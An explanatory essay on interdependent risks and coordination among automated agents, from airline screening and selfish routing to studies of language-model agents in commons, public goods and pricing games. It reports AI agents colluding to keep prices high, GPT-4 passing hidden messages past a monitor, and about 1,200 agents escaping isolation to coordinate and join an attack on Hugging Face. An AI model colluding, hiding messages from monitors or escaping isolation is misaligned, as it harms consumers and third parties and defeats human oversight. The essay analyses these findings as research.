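A computer virus can harm every machine on a network. Suppose an unprotected computer has a 10% chance of catching a virus from outside, and every such virus spreads to all the other machines. If nobody else on the network has protection, an owner should pay at most

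$$pL(1-q)^{n-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of computers and $q$ is now 0.1. This is 90 for two computers, 39 for ten and less than 1 for fifty. If everyone else has protection, the owner should pay up to 100 however large the network is. Software agents that exchange messages are more like computers than planes in this respect, since one agent can send the same malicious instruction to thousands of others.

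A few agents can sometimes lead the rest out of a bad equilibrium, which economists call tipping. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives an example with three airlines. The first two each have a 10% chance of a bomb exploding on their own plane and a 10% chance of passing one on. Screening would cost each of them 85. The third has a 50% chance of passing a bomb on. A bomb that is passed on is equally likely to reach either of the other two airlines.

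If nobody screens, the first airline would pay at most 71.25 for screening. If the second airline starts screening, this rises only to 75, so the first still refuses. The first two airlines are in a prisoner's dilemma, since they would both be better off if both screened. Once the third airline screens, however, each would pay at least 95, whatever the other does, so both screen too. (Heal and Kunreuther give 90 because they leave out the even split at this step, but the conclusion is the same.)

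The change can also spread one airline at a time. If screening cost the second airline 97, it would wait until both of the others had started.

A regulator could therefore get all three airlines to screen by persuading only one. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, show that the smallest group able to tip the rest is also the cheapest to persuade. But tipping can't work on an airline whose screening costs more than 100, because it would refuse to screen even if all the others did.

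The incentives reverse when protection also blocks harm from others, as a vaccine does. *Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems* calls this "total protection". In the two-agent example, it is worth 280 to an agent whose partner is unprotected, but only 100 if the partner is protected. If it costs 110, each agent should pay only if the other doesn't, which makes this a game of chicken over who pays.

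*Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems* (2015) also finds that such protection is most valuable to agents with many connections, since they are the most exposed. Subsidising a few agents could then backfire by giving the others less reason to protect themselves.

### Making careless agents pay

One remedy is to hold agents liable for the harm they pass on. In the two-agent example, an unprotected agent then expects to pay 300 if the other agent protects itself and 280 if it doesn't. Both agents would therefore protect themselves whether protection costs 70, 90 or 110.

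Liability works only if a court can find out who caused the loss. After the Lockerbie bombing, investigators needed many months of forensic work to establish which bag held the bomb and where it came from. Self-driving cars record much of what they sense and do, which should make their crashes easier to explain. But the company holding the records may also be the defendant. A company that can't afford the damages also has less reason to be careful.

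Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it easier to decide whom to hold responsible by requiring an authorised company to answer for how a self-driving vehicle behaves. Unlike a passenger, the company can change the software.

A regulator could instead fine unprotected agents before anything goes wrong. To make protection the better choice whatever the other agent does, the fine must be more than 10 if protection costs 90, and more than 30 if it costs 110. If protection costs 110, a fine of 20 would create a coordination problem, in which both agents might still go without. A subsidy has the same effect on their choices, but the regulator has to pay it, whereas neither agent pays a fine if both get protection. Either way, the regulator must be able to check who has protection.

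Insurers could help get agents to protect themselves, but separate insurers have the same problem as their customers. If one agent has no protection, the other's insurer saves only 80 when its customer gets protection, so it won't offer a discount large enough to cover the protection's cost of 90. A single insurer covering both agents would save 280 on each if both had protection, and could require them to get it.

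Agents can also pay one another. Suppose protection costs one agent 70 and the other 110. The first protects but the second doesn't, which adds 200 to the first agent's expected losses. If the first paid the second 50 to protect, both would gain. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022) points out that agents do cooperate on security in practice, although most research on the subject assumes they act separately. In a large group, each agent may wait for someone else to make the offer.

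An industry association can coordinate its members by excluding careless ones. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that airlines could refuse bags from any airline that doesn't screen them. Companies could similarly stop their software agents from accepting messages from unchecked systems, though this would also block some harmless ones.

### When every car takes its fastest route

Cars also delay one another without crashing. The economist Arthur Pigou gave an example in 1920. Suppose 1,000 cars must travel from a suburb to a city. A long road takes 60 minutes however many cars use it. A short road takes 6 minutes for every 100 cars on it, so it takes 60 minutes only if all the cars use it.

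If each car minimises its own travel time, all 1,000 take the short road, because it is never slower than the long one. Everyone spends 60 minutes travelling. If half the cars took the long road instead, they would still need 60 minutes, but the other half would need only 30. To see that this is the best split, let $x$ be the share of cars on the short road. The average time in hours is

$$x \cdot x + (1-x) \cdot 1 = 1 - x + x^2,$$

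which is lowest when $x$ is one half. The average is then three quarters of an hour, so selfish routing makes travel take 4/3 times as long as necessary.

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that the ratio can't exceed 4/3 in a road network of any size if each road's delay rises in a straight line with its traffic. Their proof assumes that each car is a negligible part of the traffic.

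The loss can be much greater when delays rise more steeply. If the short road's time rises with the fourth power of its traffic, the best split gives an average of about 28 minutes, but selfish cars still spend 60. The ratio of the selfish average to the best average has no upper limit as delays get steeper. But Roughgarden and Tardos found that, however steeply delays rise, selfish cars never spend more total time than twice as many cars would spend on the best routes.

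Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can make every journey longer. Suppose two routes lead to a city. Each has a wide road that always takes an hour and a narrow road that takes up to an hour, depending on traffic. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. Traffic divides equally, so each journey takes an hour and a half. The city then builds a link, which takes no time to cross, from the end of the first route's narrow road to the start of the second's. Every car now takes both narrow roads, and the journey takes two hours.

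These results apply to both human and automated drivers, but automation could bring real traffic closer to the selfish equilibrium. A person may stay on a familiar road out of habit, while software can compare every route before each trip.

### How automation changes traffic

Automation can also increase the number of trips by making travel easier. Mustapha Harb and colleagues tested this in 2018 by giving 13 people in the San Francisco area a free chauffeur for a week to simulate having a self-driving car. The distance their cars travelled rose by 83%, partly because they sent the cars on errands without riding along. Thirteen people are too few for a reliable forecast, and a free chauffeur is more tempting to use than a car whose owner pays for each mile.

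Empty self-driving cars could add to congestion in city centres. In a 2019 paper, the transport researcher Adam Millard-Ball calculated that keeping a car driving around slowly could cost its owner less than parking it. Owners would have a reason to send their cars into traffic jams, since the cars use less energy when they move slowly. In his simulation, 2,000 such cars in central San Francisco could slow traffic below two miles an hour.

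The way an automated car follows the car ahead can also affect the cars behind it. George Gunter and colleagues tested adaptive cruise control, which automatically keeps a distance from the car ahead, on seven 2018 models. All seven amplified changes in speed. In a line of such cars, if the first brakes lightly, the cars behind slow progressively more, which can cause a traffic jam.

Different software can do the opposite. In a 2018 paper, Raphael Stern and colleagues reported that one automated car could calm the stop-and-go traffic of about 20 human drivers on a circular track. The car avoided speeding up to close gaps that would soon disappear.

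In November 2022, a research group called CIRCLES tried a similar approach with 100 cars in rush-hour traffic near Nashville. Results published in 2025 suggested that drivers following closely behind the controlled cars used less fuel. This evidence is weaker than evidence from a test track because other conditions vary much more on an open motorway. Much of the benefit goes to the drivers behind, so an owner has little reason to choose a car that smooths traffic.

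### Tolls and large fleets

In Pigou's example, a toll on the short road worth 30 minutes of each driver's time would produce the best split. With 500 cars on it, the short road takes 30 minutes and the toll costs the equivalent of another 30, so both roads are equally attractive. The toll equals the total delay one more car would cause the others.

Nobody gains, however, until the government spends the revenue. Each driver still gives up the equivalent of 60 minutes, either in travel time alone or in time and money. The revenue is worth an average of 15 minutes for each of the 1,000 drivers, so if the government returns it equally, every driver is better off than before.

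Real drivers put different values on their time, so the toll tends to leave the short road to people who can afford it. Tolls also have no effect on a car programmed only to minimise travel time.

Since January 2025, New York has charged most cars $9 a day to enter lower Manhattan at busy times. The city's transit authority reported that about 11% fewer vehicles entered the area during the first year. But once the owner has paid for the day, the charge does little to discourage an empty car from circling all afternoon. A charge for each mile or minute would discourage this better, though it requires much closer tracking.

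Even without a toll, a large fleet operator has some reason to avoid congestion. A company that ran all 1,000 cars would send half of them along the long road, because it would bear all the delay. If two companies each ran half the cars, each would count the delay to its own fleet but not to its rival's. Together they would send two thirds of the traffic along the short road, and the average journey would take about 47 minutes. With ten equal companies, it would take 55 minutes.

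This works less well if other drivers can take the space the company leaves. Suppose traffic grows to 1,500 cars and one company runs 500 of them. If it moves its whole fleet to the long road, the 1,000 private cars fill the short road, which still takes 60 minutes. A company large enough to avoid this problem might also have enough market power to raise fares, so a city probably shouldn't encourage a monopoly just to reduce congestion.

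### Who gives way?

Drivers and pedestrians also have to settle who goes first. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) treats this as a game of chicken. Pedestrians often wait for cars even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver may be drunk or distracted. But pedestrians could safely step in front of an automated car if it had enough distance to stop, as Millard-Ball explains in Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*.

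Suppose being hit is 100,000 times as bad for a pedestrian as waiting. The pedestrian should step out only if the chance that the car won't stop is below about 1 in 100,000. So the pedestrian waits if one human driver in 10,000 would fail to stop, but steps out in front of an automated car that always stops, and the car's passengers wait instead.

This assumes that pedestrians can tell which cars are automated, a condition Millard-Ball raises, according to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*. If they can't, the pedestrian in this example should keep waiting until about 90% of cars are automated. People can recognise today's driverless taxis by their sensors and markings, so they may change their behaviour around them much sooner.

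Millard-Ball's university, UC Santa Cruz, reported that he thinks giving pedestrians the advantage could encourage neighbourhoods designed around walking, but that he also expects slower journeys to put some people off automated cars. A pedestrian who saves ten seconds may delay a whole line of cars. Traffic lights can reduce this delay by letting people cross in groups, if pedestrians wait for the signal.

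Cautious cars face the same pressure from other drivers. In the earlier game at the one-lane bridge, a car that goes scores 4 if the other car yields and 0 if it doesn't, while a car that yields scores 3 or 1 in the same two cases. If a share $y$ of the other cars yields, going scores $4y$ on average and yielding scores $1 + 2y$, so going is better whenever more than half of the other cars yield.

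| Share of cars that always yield | Average for a car that yields | Average for a car that goes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 2.6 | 3.2 |

Everyone does better as cautious cars become more common, but pushy drivers gain the most, so an owner who could choose a pushier car would be tempted to. If enough owners did, only half the cars would yield and the average would fall back to 2.

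Companies already feel some of this pressure. In 2025 Waymo told journalists that it had made its driverless taxis more assertive because overly passive cars disrupted the traffic around them. Assertive driving can also help other drivers, since a car that hesitates at every junction delays the people behind it.

The safety record suggests that automated cars can share roads with human drivers without being reckless. In a 2025 paper, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crashes over 56.7 million miles driven by the company's driverless taxis with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The researchers were assessing their own employer's cars. They also counted crashes rather than delays, so the figures don't show whether other road users take advantage of the taxis.

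### Rules that each car can follow alone

Thoma notes that a designer can ask which driving styles would be safest for everyone collectively. One answer is a set of rules that each car can follow without negotiating with the others, and that prevents crashes if everyone complies.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed such rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems, and called the rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Under RSS, a car must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way, and it must take care where it can't see far. It must also avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another, even when someone else has broken the rules.

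"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues for a mathematical guarantee of safety because testing alone would take too long. It suggests that society would accept automated cars only if they caused no more than one death in a billion hours of driving. Demonstrating this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to repeat the test after every change to the planning software.

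The rule for following another car considers the worst case that a driver can reasonably expect. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rule assumes it can. The rear car takes time to respond and may even accelerate during that time, then brakes at some minimum rate until it stops. The smallest safe distance between them is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}.$$

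Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time and $a$ is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$, and the front car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

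The assumptions make a big difference. In the table, both cars travel at 30 metres per second (about 67 miles an hour), and the rear car may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared before it responds. The last column assumes that every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum distance.

| Response time (seconds) | Rear car's minimum braking (m/s²) | Front car's maximum braking (m/s²) | Safe distance (metres) | Cars per lane per hour |
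|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 8 | 19 | 4,490 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 79 | 1,280 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 8 | 127 | 820 |
| 0.5 | 4 | No limit | 135 | 770 |

When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must brake as the rule requires until it has stopped or the distance is safe again. It may set off again only when the distance is safe. A car that starts at a safe distance and always follows this rule never hits the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this with a computer-checked proof, though only for movement along the road, not from side to side.

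A car applies the rules separately to each vehicle around it. Each application limits how much the car may accelerate, and the car obeys the strictest limit. It doesn't have to plan jointly with the other vehicles, which would be far harder. This works only if the rules never conflict. If a car also had to speed up whenever another vehicle approached quickly from behind, it might have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

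As long as both cars stay within RSS's assumptions, the front car's braking can't cause the rear car to hit it, which removes one way cars endanger one another. The braking can still delay everyone behind, so the cars' payoffs aren't fully independent.

The guarantee also fails if the front car stops more suddenly than the rule assumes, for example because it has hit a fallen tree. Allowing for any possible stop would mean treating every moving car as if it were stationary, which would make normal traffic impossible. A car that follows the rules may also be unable to avoid a crash if other cars surround it on a motorway and one swerves towards it. The mathematics also can't settle what counts as reasonable. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts.

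RSS also does little to stop pushy drivers from taking advantage of careful cars. Suppose a car keeps the table's 79-metre distance and another car moves into the middle of the gap. The careful car then has to drop back by about 42 metres, which delays it by 1.4 seconds at that speed. Twenty such cut-ins would add about half a minute to a journey, but they might annoy passengers out of proportion to the delay.

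If a company assumed that the car in front would brake gently, its own cars could follow more closely and avoid some cut-ins. If that assumption were wrong, people in the front car could be hurt too, and the company might not account for the full risk to them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the assumptions. They would have to weigh crashes against road capacity and need different figures for wet roads, snow and cars with weaker brakes.

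## How do AI agents behave when they compete or share a resource?

An assistant built on a language model might book a restaurant, bid for computing time or set a shop's prices. Engineers can write rules for most of a self-driving car's encounters, because it meets other road users in a few familiar ways, but nobody can write the assistant a rule for every agent it will meet. Researchers have tested such agents in small games and simulated markets. In many of these tests, the agents used up a resource they all needed. When they set prices, they often kept them high, which helped the sellers and hurt the buyers.

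### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures among agents by whether the agents have the same aims and whether people want them to cooperate.

| Failure | The agents' aims | Do people want them to cooperate? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Yes | Their choices don't fit together |
| Conflict | Partly different | Yes | They miss an outcome that is better for some and worse for none |
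| Collusion | Usually different | No | They cooperate at someone else's expense |

To show miscoordination, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to move right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to move left, following an Indian convention. In simulations with both copies on the road, the cars failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. To illustrate conflict, they describe simulations in which agents ruin a shared fishery or pasture. For collusion, they point to German petrol stations, whose profit margins rose after the stations adopted pricing software.

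Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating and predicting one another. But conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents are better at pursuing aims that clash with the common good.

An agent can contribute to a coordination problem while doing exactly what its principal wants. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical Friday evening when rival booking systems make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't eat even though tables are empty.

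Suppose 100 diners want 100 tables. Each diner's assistant can hold one table or two, and cancels any spare too late for anyone else to use it. Holding two gives a diner a choice of restaurant, whatever the other assistants do. All 100 diners eat if every assistant holds one table, but if every assistant holds two, the fastest 50 take all the tables and the other 50 diners get none. An assistant that held only one would give up its own user's choice so that one other diner could eat.

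### Using up a shared stock

Giorgio Piatti and colleagues built the best-known test of this kind, GovSim, in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In one version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month. If each takes 10 tonnes a month, the lake refills every time. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tonnes after one month and 40 after two, which is too little for a third catch of 60. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on this and two similar problems, and even the best kept the resource from running out in only 54% of runs.

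Newer models still have trouble. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a shared energy reserve. Each agent represented an electricity user with a surplus by day and a shortage at night, and was told to keep its own supply going. It could store energy privately, add some to the reserve, cut its own use or request energy from the reserve. The agents couldn't talk to each other or see what the others put in or took out.

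The reserve refilled fastest when half full, like a fish population that has both enough parents and enough food. In the standard formula, a stock $S$ with capacity $K$ grows by

$$rS\left(1 - \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

in each round. If $K$ is 100 and $r$ is 0.4, the stock grows by at most 10 a round, when it stands at 50. Users who take 10 a round can do so forever. Users who take 12 empty it in the fourteenth round, because the stock grows more slowly as it shrinks.

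Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, with four copies of one model sharing a reserve in each run. All three models preserved the reserve when the agents' needs were no greater than its maximum refill rate. When needs were 20% above that rate, requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 4% to 48% above it, depending on the model. Between the fifth and seventh rounds, the reserve fell below the level at which it refills fastest, and the agents then had less energy for themselves.

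This was avoidable even for selfish agents. The researchers calculated what four users would do if each maximised the value of its own supply and counted each round as 95% as important as the one before. Those users preserved the reserve, as did a planner acting for the whole group. The models behaved more like users who cared much less about later rounds. At that level of patience, then, the agents had no collective action problem. They simply did badly at pursuing their own interests, so better foresight might be enough to save the reserve. (Two of the three models are small, cheap ones, and larger versions might plan further ahead.)

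### Contributing to a common pool

Foresight is less helpful when an agent gains by leaving the work to others. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested this with a public goods game. Seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens in every round and could put some into a pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and shared it equally. If all seven agents use the same pool and agent $i$ contributes $c_i$, it ends up with

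$$20 - c_i + \frac{1.6\,(c_1 + \cdots + c_7)}{7}.$$

Each token an agent contributes returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to the agent itself, so a selfish agent contributes nothing.

In each of the 15 rounds, the agents could also choose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. Each token spent on a reward gave another agent 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took 3 away from one. Each agent would get 52 tokens a round if all contributed everything and 40 if none contributed, including 20 tokens set aside for rewards and punishments.

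The experiment compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table includes some of each, along with people's average contribution in the 2006 experiment that this one was based on. A free rider is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Average payoff | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
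| People | 18.3 | Not given | Not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 | 30% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 39.8 | 69% |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle to cooperate. The averages support this conclusion, but o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, and at its highest reasoning setting it contributed almost as much as GPT-4o. Differences between model families may explain part of the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models.

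Punishment can also destroy more than cooperation gains. At its highest setting, o3-mini contributed enough for each agent to earn about 47.5 tokens without punishment. The agents earned 37, less than if nobody had contributed or punished. Each punishment destroys 4 tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, so the group benefits only if later contributions rise enough to make up the loss. GPT-4o's agents gave rewards but no punishments and earned the most of any model. People in the 2006 experiment punished more often than they rewarded and still contributed nearly everything.

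Later experiments make reasoning look less important. Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues reported in *CoopEval* (2026) that recent models did not cooperate in one-off dilemmas, with or without reasoning. Models can also fail to help when they have nothing to lose by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), Yadav and colleagues told agents to maximise the group's revenue and let them share information freely. OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17% of the best possible result, while the smaller o3-mini achieved 50%. Selfish calculation can't explain that difference, since agents gained nothing by withholding information.

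### Four agents and two places

Some resources don't run down but can serve only a few users at once. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) studied these with a version of the El Farol problem, named after a bar that people enjoy only when it isn't crowded. In each round, four agents separately decided whether to request one of two places. An agent gained 1 point if it made a request and there was room, or if it stayed away and the others overloaded the system. Otherwise it lost 1 point.

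If each agent tossed a coin, there would be 16 equally likely combinations of choices. Three agents can make requests in four ways and all four in one way, so the chance of overload is

$$\frac{4 + 1}{16} = \frac{5}{16} = 31.25\%.$$

The language models did much worse. Small models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku overloaded the system in 53.8% of rounds, and large ones such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 72.5%. Mori and Johnson suspect that more capable models reason similarly about the same recent history, so they all try to use the system at once or all hold back at once.

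The coin toss is a demanding benchmark, however, because the scoring encourages requests. Against three agents that toss coins, an agent wins half the time by making a request and only one time in eight by staying away. Suppose instead that every agent makes a request with probability $p$. The two options are equally good when

$$(1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2 = p^3,$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.65. This is an equilibrium, and the system overloads in about 57% of rounds. The small models therefore did about as well as selfish players who randomise, and only the large ones did clearly worse.

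Mori and Johnson acknowledge that they didn't fully control the comparison between large and small models. Their 43 runs varied several things at once, including the personalities they gave the agents and the way they added randomness. The 72.5% overload rate is also hard to reconcile with another of their figures. An overload requires at least three of the four agents, so at that rate the average agent would help cause an overload in at least 54% of rounds. But they place 19 of 20 large-model agents from four-agent runs in a group that averages only 21%. Unless these figures come from different runs, one of them must be wrong.

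### Do these games predict real behaviour?

Small changes in the wording of instructions can greatly change the results. When Mori and Johnson gave three agents one place, groups of large models overloaded the system in 25% of rounds if the instructions described every agent as cautious, and in 89% if they described every agent as optimistic. That difference is much larger than the gap between large and small models. A test of a model therefore does little to predict how it will behave under a company's own instructions, so the company would have to test the finished agent.

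Models are also trained on text about many of these games, including textbook discussions of overfished lakes and decades of economics writing on public goods experiments. A model might repeat the textbook's selfish answer or imitate people in earlier experiments, and then behave differently in an unfamiliar situation. But familiarity with a game doesn't guarantee good play. Elif Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the Battle of the Sexes, a standard game in which two players want to meet but prefer different places. GPT-4 failed to follow its partner's pattern even when the partner just alternated between the two places.

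A model loses nothing when a simulated lake dies, but this is a smaller problem than it would be with human subjects. A person may play carelessly for pretend money, while a model gets its aim from its instructions in both the game and the real world. The games also leave out the people around the agent, which is a more important limitation. In the real world, the person or company an agent acts for can notice losses, change the agent's instructions or take a dispute to court. These interventions could prevent many of the collapses in these games, though they may come too late if the agents act within seconds.

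### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

Markets provide some evidence from outside the laboratory and show how programs can collude without communicating. Suppose two shops sell the same item at either £2 or £5, and it costs them nothing to supply. Ten customers would pay at most £10, £9, £8 and so on down to £1, respectively. They buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly between the two if the prices match. The table gives each shop's profit in pounds.

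| | Other shop charges £5 | Other shop charges £2 |
|---|---|---|
| **One shop charges £5** | 15, 15 | 0, 18 |
| **One shop charges £2** | 18, 0 | 9, 9 |

If the shops compete only once, each earns more by charging £2, whatever the other charges. Over repeated rounds, they can keep the price at £5 by responding to any price cut with one round at £2. A shop that cuts its price then earns £18 in one round and £9 in the next, a total of £27, instead of the £30 it would have earned by staying at £5.

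A program can discover this by trial and error. In Q-learning, a common method, it keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run value of charging price $a$ after seeing last round's prices $s$. After each sale it updates that estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit the program has just made, $s'$ is the new pair of prices, $\delta$ is the weight it gives to future profits and $\alpha$ controls how quickly it learns. If price cuts lead to poor profits in the next round, the last term falls and the program lowers its estimate of their value, without being told its rival's strategy.

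Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested programs that learn to set prices in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). With two sellers, the programs typically captured 70–90% of the extra profit a monopoly would make compared with normal competition. With four sellers, the share was still 56%. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Learning took about 850,000 rounds on average, far too long for most real shops. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that high prices can also arise because programs stop exploring too soon, before they have learned to compete.

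Language models don't need such long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish and colleagues found that pricing agents built on GPT-4 reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds. Seemingly innocent changes to the instructions affected how far prices rose above that level, and the agents' written plans suggested that they were trying to avoid price wars. Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing up the market. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which language-model agents did this without being told to.

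A 2020 working paper on German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues suggests that something similar happens in real markets. In places with only two stations, margins didn't change when one adopted pricing software but rose by 28% when both did, and the rise took about a year to appear. This is consistent with the programs learning not to undercut each other. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from how their prices moved, so they may have misclassified some.

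When the two shops both charge £5 instead of £2, each earns £15 instead of £9, which counts as successful cooperation by the standards of the public goods game. At £2, though, nine people buy and pay £36 less in total than they would have been willing to. At £5, six people buy and that saving falls to £15. The customers lose £21, more than the £12 the shops gain between them. Whether interests align therefore depends on whose interests count, and a payoff table that lists only the agents omits the effects on everyone else.

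The same is true outside markets. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate in July 2026. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Because the agents cooperated so well with one another, they were more dangerous to others. Training agents to be more cooperative could make such incidents worse unless developers also specify whom the agents should cooperate with.

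### People who delegate to machines

How agents treat others also depends on what people ask of them. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch had participants choose between their own comfort in a car and the good of the environment. People who programmed a self-driving car in advance chose more cooperatively than people who made the decisions as they drove. The researchers attribute this difference to the immediate selfish reward being less vivid when people write a rule ahead of time. They found a similar effect in a task unrelated to cars.

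Delegation can also make people behave worse, depending on how they instruct the machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% when they wrote explicit rules for a machine. When they only had to choose a goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12–16% were honest. A broad goal lets people profit from cheating without telling the machine to cheat. Users of today's assistants usually give them goals instead of detailed rules, so de Melo's encouraging result may not apply there.

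People also have to decide whether to check an AI system's work. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) argues that delegation habits that suit each individual can add up to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose ten analysts each use AI to write one entry for a shared database. Checking an entry takes its author two hours. If it goes unchecked, each of the ten later spends half an hour on corrections. An analyst who skips the check saves two hours and spends only half an hour correcting that entry, so all ten skip it, and each spends five hours on corrections instead of two on checking.

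Hila's paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this dilemma occurs. The dilemma arises only if most of the harm falls on other people, since an analyst who personally lost more than two hours to every unchecked entry would check it anyway. Hila suggests people can avoid the bad outcome by communicating and setting standards for their institutions. But habits may be hard to change once everyone relies on unchecked work.

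### Which remedies have worked?

In GovSim, groups of agents used more of a shared resource when they couldn't communicate. Piatti and colleagues also found that agents preserved the resource better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Communication helps less when an agent gains by breaking a promise, and in a market it can help sellers collude. Monitoring their messages may not prevent this. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages undetected 26% of the time, and stronger models may do better.

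The right remedy depends on why the agents fail. Yadav and colleagues found that explicit instructions on how to share information doubled the performance of models that had trouble carrying out the task. A tiny reward for sharing improved the performance of models that could share but often didn't.

A contract can change the incentives. In the cap game described earlier, an agent gains 1 by keeping its cap, whatever the other does. If both agents sign a contract under which anyone who keeps a cap pays the other 1.5, an agent does better by 0.5 if it gives its cap away. This works only if someone can observe what the agents did and enforce the payment. Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts, repeated play, reputations, and mediators that choose on the agents' behalf. Contracts and mediators were the most effective with capable models. Repeated play worked much less well when agents kept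 changing partners, as they would on the open internet.

Rules with automatic penalties have also reduced collusion. Some of the researchers who ran the energy experiment had earlier simulated markets in which language-model agents chose how much to sell. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and in 5.6% when a separate program looked for signs of it and imposed published penalties. Simply telling the agents not to collude made no reliable difference. This is strong evidence that enforcement worked in the simulation, but a regulator in a real market would find it much harder to tell collusion from ordinary price movements.

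Agents that govern themselves don't necessarily adopt good rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a fishery in which five agents propose rules, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. They can fine members, move resources between them or expel someone. In the hardest version, fishing alone can't support all five. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including laws to expel members, and then voted them down. Longer reasoning and a starting stock of resources each helped somewhat. The votes are hard to judge, because many people would want an assistant to hesitate before expelling someone, even to save the rest.

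Human institutions also rely on people keeping the same identity over time. Törnberg points out that an operator can escape an agent's bad reputation or ban by copying, replacing or renaming the agent. He therefore wants institutions to hold an identifiable person or organisation responsible for each agent. His proposals include making agents contribute to shared resources before they can use them, and giving those affected by decisions a way to appeal. He presents these as hypotheses and suggests testing them by placing matched groups of agents under different rules.

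Someone would still have to enforce the rules. A company can impose them on its own agents, but companies whose agents share an environment would first have to agree on the rules, and each might prefer rules that restrict the others more than itself.
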